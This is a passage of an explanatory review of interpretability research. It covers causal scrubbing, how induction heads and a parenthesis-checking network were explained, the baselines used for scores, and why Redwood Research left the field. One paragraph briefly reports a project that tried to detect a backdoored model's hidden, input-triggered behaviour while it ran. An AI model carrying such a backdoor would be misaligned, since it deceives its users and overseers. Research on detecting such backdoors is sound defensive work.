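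At least three circuits therefore reproduced the prediction without being fully responsible for it. The researchers attribute such cases to redundant pathways. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect, so the circuits do contain important parts of the model.

Comparison with random circuits is an easier test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets. This rules out chance, but a circuit can beat much larger random ones and still fail to match the model, as the IOI circuit did in the tests by Shi and colleagues.

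### Circuits in weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers tried to make circuits easier to find by training transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a simple Python task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and fixed every pruned part at its average activation.

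At the same loss, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits from ordinary models. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, much as head 0.0 does in Redwood's parenthesis checker. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the unpruned model did make this mistake. A successful prediction about the unpruned model is better evidence than low loss in the pruned one, but it tests only part of the mechanism. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that average activations are an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some variant of causal scrubbing.

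Jacob Drori reproduced the main findings in small models trained on stories, then looked for signs that the circuits were misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, he describes pruning a model for a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods," the model had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

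The model had not learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have created the ability by choosing which parts to delete. The larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. Comparing the circuit's behaviour with the full model's would expose the problem, but a low loss on the task does not.

Pruning also changed how the remaining parts worked. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. It still worked because the remaining values were large only at names. In another circuit, a node switched from responding to male names to responding to female names after pruning.

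Drori's clearest result concerns a simplified IOI task in which the pronoun should match the first name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". He pruned the model using only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

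The full model was right on 81 percent of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule and almost always failed on same-gender sentences. Good performance on the original task therefore didn't identify a unique circuit, or even the right rule.

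These results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set deleted parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but he later thought that replacing them with averages might have given more faithful ones. He also found that a normalisation step could amplify the weak signals left after pruning. Preventing this made the circuits larger, and it improved their performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

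A commenter suggested that pruning succeeds too easily because it can delete parts whose effects cancel out. As a remedy, the commenter proposed something like Redwood's adversary. After the researcher chooses which parts to keep, the adversary chooses which of the others to disable, trying to make the loss as high as possible. Drori thought that ideas like causal scrubbing were on the right track for measuring faithfulness, though possibly too strict.

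### Model size, training data and specificity

The explanations that held up best are of small networks that do a single task. A hard-coded transformer contains little besides its program, and the modular addition network learned only to add. GPT-2 small learned from a wide range of text, so mechanisms it learned for other purposes can also affect how it completes a sentence about John and Mary.

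But a small network with one task can still be hard to explain fully, as the parenthesis checker's 72 percent shows. Part of the reason may be that most of its training strings were random, so rough proportions were usually enough for a correct answer. Modular addition leaves less room for approximation, because an answer off by one is wrong. This is a guess, especially since Chan gave no score for modular addition.

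The results for the discovered circuits in Shi and colleagues' study don't separate the effects of model size and training data either. The induction circuit did better than the two from GPT-2 small, but it came from a model that was both smaller and trained differently. The docstring circuit also came from a small model, and it failed at least two of the three tests.

The evidence that more specific explanations score lower is stronger because researchers varied the explanation while keeping the network and the data the same. Variengien's score fell from 50 to 22 percent when he specified how the heads communicate, and Redwood's parenthesis scores fell in a similar way. Shi and colleagues tested only which connections matter, not what information they carry. Many evaluations from 2025 and 2026 likewise score a set of neurons or connections without a description of what each one does. Such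 a set can score well even if the researchers' description of its parts is wrong, as Drori found when he compared the same nodes before and after pruning.

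## Why earlier inspection suggested a fuller understanding

Before anyone applied causal scrubbing to the two networks, researchers had studied their mechanisms closely by looking at where heads attend and removing heads to see what stopped working. Anthropic's researchers had also read part of the induction mechanism directly from the weights of similar models. Much of what they found was correct, but none of these methods measured how much of what a head does was missing from the explanation.

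### What attention patterns leave open

Head 1.6 attends from the last "urs" to "ley", as the standard account predicts, but its attention pattern contains only the final weights. Many different mixtures of token embeddings and layer 0 outputs in the queries and keys would produce the same pattern.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "ley" gets an attention score of 6 and 99 other positions get 0. The head then gives "ley" a weight of

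e⁶ / (e⁶ + 99) ≈ 0.80

Suppose also that half of the score depends on the embedding of "urs" in the query, and the eight layer 0 heads contribute the other half equally. Removing one head's share lowers the weight only to 0.74, but removing all eight lowers it to 0.17. The attention pattern alone gives no reason to suspect these extra routes, and removing them one at a time might make each look minor. In Redwood's tests, restoring routes of this kind produced the largest gain of any refinement.

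An attention pattern can also make a head's computation look more complex than it is. Head 0.2 seems to search a whole passage for copies of " Democratic", but its output is the same as if it attended only to its own position.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that looking at attention patterns on a single text "can't give us very high confidence" about how heads behave in general. They added that an induction head's pattern shows which token it predicts will recur, but not that it relies on a previous-token head to find that token. Someone who looked only at patterns would misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

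To find out how the heads work together, they turned to the weights, where the software bug that Olah later reported made the mechanism look simpler than it was. They measured the connection between two heads by multiplying their weight matrices and taking the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, the software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. This doesn't affect the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), but it can change the norm. For example, take

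A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Every entry of AB is zero, whereas BA has a norm of 1, although both products have a trace of zero.

According to Olah's correction, the faulty calculation responded very strongly to the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head but filtered out other kinds of connection. It therefore highlighted the connection that the standard account needed and hid some that the account left out.

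### What removing a part can establish

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The results are strong evidence that induction heads matter in small attention-only models, but they reveal little about how the heads work. Removing a head that matches one token could cause the same damage as removing a head that matches three.

Ablation can also be misleading about the other heads. When Olsson and colleagues removed most of these, in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, seemed to increase. Suppose the loss normally falls from 4.0 to 3.6, and after an ablation it falls from 4.5 to 4.0. The model is now worse at both positions, but its measured in-context learning has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the preceding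 text, so damaging the first ability leaves more for the second to contribute.

Some researchers also tested the parts they considered unimportant. Redwood Research cites Nanda and Lieberum's work on modular addition, in which removing the frequencies in their explanation greatly increased the loss, while removing other frequencies at random had no effect. This is closer to what causal scrubbing tests. Chan later reported that the explanation of modular addition held up under scrubbing.

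Elhage and colleagues had even tested one part of their account jointly. They were concerned that routes on which a layer 1 head copies what a layer 0 head has already copied might matter together, even if each was negligible alone. They recorded the model's attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and all such routes removed at once, and the loss changed little.

Because the attention patterns were fixed, this experiment could test only what the heads copy. Elhage and colleagues stressed that it gave no evidence about the queries and keys. They mentioned that variants of the method could test those too, but reported no such experiment. In Redwood's later results, the claim about values came closest to the truth, and most of the shortfall was in the queries and keys, which this experiment had not tested.

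Checking the claims one at a time could also have made the explanation look more complete than it was. The claims about keys and values scored 79 and 90 percent separately, but all three claims together scored 35 percent. Redwood's researchers also found their intuitions unreliable in the parenthesis experiments. Some changes they expected to help made little difference, while small errors in the account of head 2.1 lowered the score substantially.

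### Clean examples and ordinary text

The most impressive support for the induction account came from tests on repeated random tokens. Elhage and colleagues called these probably the hardest test for induction heads, since the usual statistics of language are no help. Passing the test is good evidence that a head can do induction, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing else, because random text has few other regularities for the head to use.

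Tests on repeated random tokens also can't distinguish a head that needs one matching token from one that needs several. When a block of random tokens repeats, nearly every token in the second copy has the same predecessors as in the first, so both kinds of head attend to almost the same positions. They would behave differently in ordinary text, which has many places where only the current token matches.

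Redwood's example phrase, "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", was also too simple to reveal how head 0.0 behaves after quotation marks, "a" or "an", because it contains none of them. The short web text in which the researchers first identified the head did contain a couple of exceptions, but so few in one passage are easy to treat as noise. They had to look at more text before they could write a rule for such cases.

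Olah described a worse failure from his early work at Anthropic. He had studied how language models do arithmetic using only arithmetic expressions, and he immediately saw patterns that suggested a partial explanation. When he returned to the full range of training text, he found that the components he had identified also did other things, which were often their main function. He called this a casual investigation, much less rigorous than causal scrubbing. But he had a similar concern about causal scrubbing on narrow datasets, since an explanation can pass the test on such a dataset and still mislead people about what the components do elsewhere.

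### The plot made before the parenthesis tests

Inspection had exposed flaws in the explanation of the parenthesis checker before the scrubbing experiments. Redwood's researchers plotted random strings as points. A point's horizontal position showed how strongly head 2.0's output favoured "balanced" or "unbalanced", and its vertical position showed the same for head 2.1. If each head performed its assigned test perfectly, the points would form four clusters, one in each corner.

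| Strings | Expected from head 2.0 | Expected from head 2.1 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Balanced | Balanced | As expected |
| Fail only the start-and-count test | Unbalanced | Balanced | As expected |
| Fail only the horizon test | Balanced | Unbalanced | Head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" on about half |
| Fail both tests | Unbalanced | Unbalanced | Head 2.1 sometimes favoured "balanced" |

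The researchers concluded from the plot that their account was "flawed or incomplete". Strings that fail only the horizon test pass the start-and-count test, so the researchers could see that head 2.0 must be using something else as well.

The plot could not show how much these flaws would matter, and both are easy to overlook in a normal run. When a string fails only the horizon test, head 2.1 should already provide evidence of imbalance, and any similar evidence from head 2.0 supports the correct answer. When head 2.1 misses a failure in a string that fails both tests, head 2.0 can still catch it. The network classifies 99.99 percent of random strings correctly, so its accuracy does not reveal that the explanation is incomplete.

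Scrubbing separates signals that normally occur together. In experiment 1b, when the reference string is balanced, head 2.0 can run on any string that passes the start-and-count test, including "())(", which fails the horizon test. If the plot is a good guide, head 2.0 will push towards "unbalanced" on about half of such strings, although the correct label, taken from the reference string, is "balanced". The effect on the average loss depends on how common these strings are, how strong the head's output is, and what the other heads contribute. These strings are rare in the dataset, so errors on half of them could have only a small effect in this experiment.

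The tests never measured the effect of this flaw separately, because no hypothesis included the suspected route through head 1.1. The plot showed that something was missing, and the 72 percent score measured the combined effect of all the errors.

The plots showed head 2.0's check on the first parenthesis more clearly than the score in experiment 1a did. Inspection could also suggest an improvement without showing why it would work. The plot that favoured the adjusted proportion used only the highest value in each string, but the gain in experiment 3b came from other positions.

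### One name for a mechanism and a behaviour

In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Variengien argues that people overestimate what researchers know because "induction head" has two definitions. He wrote it after six months of interpretability research at Redwood.

The 2021 paper defined induction heads by their mechanism in a two-layer model, where a previous-token head supplies the information that the induction head uses to find its target. The 2022 paper defined them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, using two scores. For a sequence A B ... A, the prefix-matching score measures how much the head attends from the second A to B. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the logit for B relative to other tokens.

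Olsson and colleagues said they had been "a bit vague" about the definition of an induction head in their earlier paper, where they used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They changed to a definition they could apply without analysing weights, because that analysis is much harder in large models with MLP layers.

A head with the two-layer mechanism also shows the behaviour, but the reverse need not be true. GPT-2, for instance, appears to have induction heads that find their targets through copied position information. The confusion arises when someone combines two findings:

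1. In a small model, induction heads find their targets with the help of a previous-token head.
2. In large models, induction heads may account for most in-context learning.

The first statement defines induction heads by mechanism and the second by behaviour, so together they only seem to imply that the two-head mechanism may account for most in-context learning in large models. Variengien reported that many people he had talked to wrongly believed researchers had worked out the mechanism in larger models. He thought it overly optimistic to infer how a head in layer 28 of a model with 10 billion parameters works from its behaviour on random tokens, especially as the explanation was already incomplete for two-layer models.

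Press coverage also made it easy to assume that researchers had confirmed the induction-head mechanism in large models, when the evidence there was mostly about behaviour and correlations during training. Quanta Magazine (2022) described an induction head as a head that works with another head in an earlier layer, then reported that "the findings carry over" to full-scale transformers, though it fairly said only that induction heads "appear to strongly contribute" to the abilities of large models.

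The behavioural scores also do not measure what a head does with ordinary text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. When a passage was repeated in English, French and German, this head attended to the earlier-language equivalent of the next word. A test on random tokens could not have revealed this ability, because random tokens have no translations.

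Variengien gives another example from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Heads 9.6 and 9.9, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output, while heads 5.5 and 6.9 supply information to other heads that influence where the name movers attend. All four are in the top 10 percent on both induction scores despite these different roles. He also reported that he and his colleagues had found heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant text but score low for induction. He suspected that some heads perform complicated processing on natural text and perform induction when random tokens provide no other usable structure.

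### Who overstated the account

In a retrospective comment on causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote that the results showed induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed", and he referred readers to Variengien's post for a clearer statement of this point. Variengien, however, was describing a mistake by people who cited the papers. He noted that the papers themselves don't claim that the simple mechanism explains induction heads in large models.

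Both papers contain substantial hedges. Elhage and colleagues called their work "very preliminary" and noted that some two-layer models develop a head that attends further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match longer sequences. Redwood later found something similar. Olsson and colleagues described their case about large models as "only the beginnings of evidence" and listed other possible explanations.

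Claims about small models were less cautious. The 2021 paper called the behaviour on random tokens "pretty strong evidence that our hypothesis of induction heads is right". The 2022 paper claimed a near-complete account of small attention-only models and stated that information about the attended token is "quite irrelevant" to where a head attends for induction. This last claim may be true of induction itself, but it is a poor description of everything such heads do. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found evidence that head 1.5 uses information about the attended token for parroting.

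Redwood tested its own model, so its 35 percent result doesn't directly refute the analysis of Anthropic's model. But Olah's correction showed that that analysis was incomplete too. He later said that he and his colleagues had misunderstood the heads in Anthropic's model, and he blamed the bug. He rejected the broader criticism that Redwood's refinements contradicted their view of induction heads. He wrote that they had always thought such heads could match longer sequences, and that they had chosen the model because it seemed the simplest case, not because it was representative.

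The 2021 paper's treatment of one-layer models caused a similar dispute. Elhage and colleagues described these models as a combination of tables for pairs of tokens and for "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the probability that C comes next. They said they would "rigorously show this correspondence", and some readers took this to mean an exact mathematical equivalence. A commenter later called that claim wrong. A head's attention weights must add to 1, so the influence of A also depends on the other tokens in the text, which a fixed table of triples can't capture. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, but only in a technical aside.

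Redwood's researchers also asked some of the 2022 paper's authors to guess how much loss the standard account would recover. The guesses were roughly right, and the result did not greatly surprise Redwood's researchers either. This suggests that the authors did not expect the simple mechanism to explain nearly everything the heads do. The evidence is weak, though, because Redwood published neither the guesses nor the number of people it asked. The authors may also have guessed low because they expected a severe test, rather than because they thought the account had large gaps.

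The earlier work therefore overstated how completely small models were understood, partly because of an error that Olah later corrected. It was mainly readers who made the stronger claim that the same simple mechanism explains induction heads in large models, although using one name for both definitions made that mistake more likely.

Some critics, in turn, may have overstated how incomplete the explanation is. In a separate discussion, one commenter defended the simple algorithm as an example of what attention can do, even if it doesn't fully match the model. Another replied that the algorithm "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". Redwood's experiments don't establish this, because a score of 35 percent doesn't measure how much of the heads' work is simple induction.

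## What the unexplained remainder means

The standard account of induction fell 65 points short of a full score, and the full explanation of the parenthesis checker fell 28 points short. These gaps can't show which network the researchers understood better, because the two scales start from different baselines. Redwood Research's appendix describes shuffling the network's outputs as the baseline for both sets of experiments, but the published induction figures start from the much lower loss that results from running the two heads on unrelated text.

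### A constant guess beats the full parenthesis explanation

About 26 percent of the test strings are balanced. A predictor that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26 percent has an average loss of

−0.26 × ln(0.26) − 0.74 × ln(0.74) ≈ 0.57

On the parenthesis scale, it scores

(4.30 − 0.57) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 87%

The full explanation scored 72 percent, with a loss of 1.22. That loss is worse than the loss of a predictor that makes the same guess for every string. The table shows the parenthesis results on the published scale and on a scale where this constant guess counts as 0 percent.

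| Experiment | Loss | Score from shuffled outputs | Score from constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| 1b | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 2b | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 3a | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
| 3b | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

With the constant guess as the baseline, the experiments keep the same order, but the differences between them become about seven and a half times as large. In the control for experiment 2a, for instance, randomising head 0.0's output lowers the score by about 30 points, compared with about four on the published scale.

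Redwood chose shuffling over a constant guess because shuffling corresponds to a hypothesis that causal scrubbing can test, namely that the network's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. A constant guess has no corresponding hypothesis, because scrubbing only swaps activations that the network really produces. This network is nearly always confident, so swaps are unlikely to make it answer "26 percent" every time. The researchers wanted to explain why the network makes its actual guesses, which are confident.

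One of the researchers raised the comparison in a comment under the results and apologised for leaving it out of the post. The researcher still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network remains very confident after losing some of the information that justified its confidence. A fairer comparison would first correct the confidence by rescaling the log-odds:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

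One would choose *a* and *b* to minimise the loss on the dataset. Setting *a* to zero gives a constant guess, so the best choice of *a* and *b* can't do worse than a constant guess. The researcher expected the best choice to do much better but reported no result.

The published accuracy gives some support to this defence. The scrubbed network was right on 82 percent of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74 percent. Suppose one keeps the scrubbed network's answers but sets its confidence to 82 percent every time. Its loss becomes

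−0.82 × ln(0.82) − 0.18 × ln(0.18) ≈ 0.47

This is lower than the constant guess's 0.57, so the answers do contain information about the strings, which overconfidence hides. But on a scale where the constant guess scores 0 percent, a loss of 0.47 scores only 18 percent.

Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, objected to relying on such figures. Lin wrote that "you shouldn't expect anyone else to care about your worse-than-rock numbers" (a "rock" in the discussion was a constant guess) without extensive justification, including tests by an adversary. Recalibration supplies part of that justification because it can show that the scrubbed network retains useful information, but it can't show that this information supports the particular mechanism in the hypothesis, which is what an adversary would test.

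### Where the missing points come from

Several faults can lower a score. Redwood Research thought the parenthesis explanation probably fell short because it leaves out some routes by which information travels and describes some features imperfectly. Strict sampling can also multiply a small error, as it did when head 2.1 received its input from up to 42 different strings. Researchers can also state a correct idea in a way that allows harmful swaps.

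Changing one thing at a time can show whether a gap comes from missing routes or from a poor description of a feature. When Redwood opened the extra layer 0 routes for induction, the hypothesis still specified the same tokens, so the rise from 35 to 62 percent came from the missing routes. Experiment 1b kept the routes of 1a and changed only the feature attributed to two heads, so its five-point gain came from a better description of that feature.

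The adjusted horizon test gives evidence of multiplication, because it helped only when head 2.1's input came from a different string at every position.

A more direct check would swap one position, then two, then more, and record how the loss grows. If rare false alarms are the cause, the loss should start small and rise with each added swap. A large loss after only one swap would need another explanation. Redwood's researchers swapped single positions but did not report such a curve.

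Part of the induction shortfall came from how the researchers wrote the hypothesis. Hypothesis 4 raised the joint score from 76 to 86 percent, largely because it stated the claim better by no longer transferring some heads' attention weights between texts.

Random noise inside the network might seem another obvious cause, but noise with no structure should leave almost no gap, since scrubbing only replaces it with similar noise. Take a neuron that represents two variables and squares their weighted sum:

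(*cx*₁ + *dx*₂)² = *c*²*x*₁² + *d*²*x*₂² + 2*cdx*₁*x*₂

Redwood's appendix explains the first two terms, which each concern one variable, and treats the last, the interference between them, as noise.

A gap can appear if the network corrects for the noise. Suppose interference adds an error *e* with variance σ², and another component subtracts 0.8*e*. The remaining error is 0.2*e*, which adds 0.04σ² to the average squared loss. If scrubbing takes the interference and the correction from two unrelated inputs, the correction no longer cancels most of the error, and the added loss rises to σ² + 0.64σ² = 1.64σ². Treating the interference as random would then leave a working part of the network out of the explanation.

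Random variation in the experiment can't account for much of the parenthesis shortfall either, because the standard error of the final result corresponds to less than two percentage points.

Even with a complete list of faults, there would be no unique way to divide the missing points among them, because the gain from repairing one depends on which others have already been repaired. In the induction experiments, the joint score was close to the product of the scores for queries, keys and values. Repairing the queries first, from 51 to 97 percent, would raise the product from 36 to 69 percent, a gain of 33 points. Repairing them after the keys and values had reached their final scores would raise it from about 47 to 88 percent, a gain of 42 points.

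No experiment separates the causes of the final 28-point shortfall on the parenthesis test. The suspected route through head 1.1 was not tested, so it could account for a small or large share of the shortfall.

### Partly right and open to repair

Redwood originally judged the parenthesis explanation "reasonably, but not completely, accurate". The researchers thought it captured a lot of what the network was doing and that the shortfall came from subtle errors.

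The induction results best support this view. The researchers started from the standard account and raised its score from 35 percent to 86 or 89 percent while keeping its central idea, that the heads look for an earlier match and copy what followed it. They believed it would have been much harder to reach such a precise account with informal checks alone.

Chris Olah defended the original idea along similar lines. He distinguished a component that does several jobs from one whose single job researchers have described imprecisely. Suppose they label a neuron a golden retriever detector and later find that it responds to U-shaped floppy ears in several breeds. Their theory was wrong, but that doesn't mean the neuron does several unrelated things. In his view, Redwood had mostly refined the description of induction heads in this way.

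Longer matches fit Olah's analogy well, but parroting fits it less well because a head that copies names regardless of the current token isn't matching anything. Olah allowed that induction heads might have secondary functions, but thought that knowing a head's main function was enough for many purposes. He based his view of their main function on informal inspection of many random examples, which he acknowledged was not rigorous.

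Repairs also have drawbacks. The final one for induction gained three points with a list of special cases that the researchers already knew to be partly wrong. If every exception needs its own rule, an explanation can approach 100 percent by becoming nearly as complicated as the network. Redwood's appendix includes a similar point about neurons that represent several features. Explaining them fully generally requires an explanation as large as the network would be if each feature had its own component.

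### A test that may ask too much

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 induction paper, welcomed causal scrubbing but worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". He didn't develop the point in his comment, but a problem that Redwood itself had acknowledged can be used to support it.

Causal scrubbing allows a swap only if two inputs have exactly the same value under the hypothesis. Yet researchers treat the hypothesis as an approximation when they judge the result, accepting it even if the scrubbed model doesn't preserve performance exactly. Redwood called this an inconsistency in its approach.

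When a hypothesis involves a continuous quantity, researchers have to choose between a rule that forbids near matches and one that ignores large differences. Suppose a component represents the proportion of opening parentheses. If the hypothesis uses the proportion itself, causal scrubbing can't replace an activation for 0.50 with one for 0.49, although the two may be nearly identical. If the hypothesis uses only whether the proportion is at most 0.5, causal scrubbing can exchange activations for 0 and 0.50, even though a network with a gradual threshold might treat those cases quite differently.

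Redwood had done some work on a generalised version of causal scrubbing that gives each possible swap its own probability, so a hypothesis could favour near matches. This would also let researchers search for hypotheses with gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. But Redwood had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses. The 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction* takes a related approach, including causal scrubbing in a broader theory and allowing for degrees of faithfulness.

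Shlegeris responded to Nanda's concern by arguing that damage from a permitted swap proves that something in the hypothesis is wrong. That is correct, but it doesn't show how wrong the hypothesis is. A claim that holds at 97 percent of positions is literally false but could still be an excellent summary. Loosening the standard would require someone to decide how much error is acceptable, which depends on the explanation's purpose. The current standard is not impossibly high, since Chan reported that the explanation of modular addition held up well.

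### A score without a settled meaning

In 2023, a few months after publication, Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He called this a substantial mistake and credited Lin, among others, with pressing him on it.

He gave the scores for induction and parentheses as "numbers like 20% and 50%", which are lower than the published 35 and 72 percent. He didn't explain the difference, so his figures are best read as rough recollections or results on some other scale.

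He would have been inclined to think the explanations basically correct if they had scored around 95 percent. With lower scores, he thought researchers had to call them partially correct and work out how useful that made them. He found it plausible that they were already good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they were so incomplete as to be useless for that.

The final parenthesis experiment illustrates his difficulty. All of these figures describe the same scrubbed network:

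| Measure | What counts as 0% | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Shuffled outputs | 72% |
| Loss | Constant guess | −113% |
| Loss, with confidence set to 82% | Constant guess | 18% |
| Accuracy | Shuffled outputs | 54% |
| Accuracy | Always "unbalanced" | 31% |

None of these calculations is wrong, and none measures the share of the mechanism that the researchers understood.

Scores are easier to use for comparing hypotheses about the same network than for judging one hypothesis alone. Redwood's researchers reported that no parenthesis score was obviously good or bad by itself, though they could say whether it was better or worse than another. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the correct order of additions likewise stood out because the researchers had tested all 24 orders.

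Researchers could also interpret a single score by testing many alternative explanations of the same component and seeing whether the proposed one does unusually well. The result would depend on which alternatives they chose. A claim about head 0.0 might easily beat random functions of the string but barely beat other kinds of counting. Beating random functions would show that counting matters, but researchers would need the comparison with other kinds of counting to test which count the head performs.

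*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) gives a broader reason for such comparisons. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce similarly plausible artefacts. A score is more informative when researchers know what score the same method would produce when there is nothing to find.

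### Explanations too incomplete to use

Shlegeris was harsher in his later review of the causal scrubbing work. He still considered its measure of explanation the most reasonable available, "by a pretty large margin". He thought the explanations scored badly because they were unimpressive, and he doubted that interpretability research would ever produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. To his knowledge, nobody had produced any.

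His argument is stronger because the networks Redwood chose were both tiny, and one performed a task with a short, known algorithm. If detailed explanations lose much of the performance even in these networks, there is little reason to expect better from a large language model.

Thomas Kwa asked in the discussion whether this pessimism also applied to circuits without labels, meaning sets of components that are known to do a task when nobody has explained what each one represents. Another participant replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits. The distinction matters because a researcher could find all the important components and still be unable to say what they compute.

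The missing part might also be impossible to describe simply. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who both co-wrote the causal scrubbing post, compare neural networks with living cells. Biologists can often treat a protein as a unit because its parts are attached and interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris doubts that a neural network's activations form comparable groups. If they don't, any description more abstract than the network's arithmetic will lose a lot of information. Greenblatt sees this as a reason to expect difficulty but says it doesn't rule out success.

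The tests on the two small networks can't settle whether the unexplained remainder has a simple description. The large gains for induction show that some of the missing information had one, but the remaining 11 points might or might not. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are partly an attempt to avoid this problem, because training a network with few connections tends to produce smaller, more separate parts.

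### Olah's larger worry

A low score at least shows researchers that there is a problem. In the discussion, Olah wrote that he worried much more about explanations that hold on the data under study but fail elsewhere than about incomplete explanations of a network's general behaviour. He wanted to know whether models would be safe in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation tied to a narrow dataset might be misleading about those situations.

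He illustrated the difference with proteins that compete to bind to a target. One scientist records how strongly each protein binds, and another records which proteins block which others in practice. The second record is simpler and may be accurate for every combination seen so far, but only the first lets someone predict what an unusual combination will do.

Because of this concern, he leaned towards training a small model on a narrow task rather than studying a real language model on that task. In a large model, features that are inactive on the narrow data could share the same neurons and change what those neurons do on other text. In a small model studied on all its training data, anything the researchers have missed should appear as unexplained loss. On this view, an explanation that leaves some loss unexplained is safer than one that seems complete but has errors outside the dataset.

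A commenter largely agreed and applied the point to indirect object identification. After skimming a lot of web text, they thought sentences in the task's exact form were not very typical, so there was little reason for the model to do especially well on them. But they also saw a use for narrow studies, because people will want to know why a model behaves strangely on one kind of input, and the answer will probably involve what the model does on other inputs too.

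Redwood's tests were themselves narrower than training, so even a score of 100 percent would have left Olah's worry untouched.

### Redwood leaves interpretability

When Redwood published causal scrubbing in December 2022, it expected the method to be a large part of its future interpretability work. At about the same time, Shlegeris began to doubt the whole programme. During a week's break in a mechanistic interpretability course that Redwood was running, he thought about whether the work deserved so much effort and became much more pessimistic. A few months later, Redwood stopped trying to produce mechanistic explanations.

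In his review, Shlegeris credited causal scrubbing with helping to persuade the group to stop. He was glad of that and wished the group had never started. The scores were part of the reason, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that they also felt they were making little progress beyond earlier work, which had itself achieved less than they had believed. Greenblatt felt that the literature had given a false impression of how much researchers understood, though he acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have read it carelessly.

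The researchers then asked which safety problems required detailed explanations of a network's internals. There often seemed to be an easier approach to the problems they considered. In the first half of 2023, they looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give them an advantage over studying its behaviour alone. In one project, they tried to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, while the model was running. They tried complicated methods, some related to causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple ones worked better.

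This history shows that the people who knew the method best lost confidence in the explanations it tested, but it isn't independent evidence that better explanations are impossible. A group can leave a field because alternatives look better, and Shlegeris now thinks some interpretability research is worthwhile for other reasons.

### Why few others adopted the method

Shlegeris wrote that there had been little follow-up on causal scrubbing and suggested three causes. The method is moderately annoying to implement. It makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. And researchers in the field don't pay much attention to whether explanations are faithful, while Redwood had not convinced many people that a low score meant an important failure.

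Causal scrubbing had no public implementation at first, and someone replied that interested readers should write their own because Redwood's software was more trouble than it was worth. A reader wrote a limited version over a weekend, and Redwood's code later became public. The computation needed to run the method on densely connected hypotheses remained a problem.

Lawrence Chan agreed that adoption was limited, partly because of discouraging scores, but he thought Shlegeris had understated the follow-up work. He pointed to tests on toy models, where the method had decent success, and to Erik Jenner's closely related research, which was then still active. Both accounts can be accurate, because Shlegeris had asked whether the method changed how other people evaluate explanations, while most of Chan's examples show that it works on very small networks.

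Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, according to one of ACDC's authors. ACDC starts from a task and looks for the connections that matter, whereas causal scrubbing usually starts from a specific explanation. Nanda had hoped that causal scrubbing could find circuits as well as check them, and ACDC applies the idea to finding them.

In 2022, Redwood complained that researchers generally relied on ad hoc methods to evaluate explanations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal interpretability, described most studies in much the same way and concluded that the lack of shared foundations made progress hard to measure. This fits Shlegeris's account of the field's priorities, although it doesn't show why researchers passed over causal scrubbing in particular.

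### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Shlegeris proposed that researchers give the scores a meaning by searching for explanations that do well under causal scrubbing, then checking whether those explanations help with a separate task, such as finding inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same answer. He compared this with language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by whether they produce useful answers.

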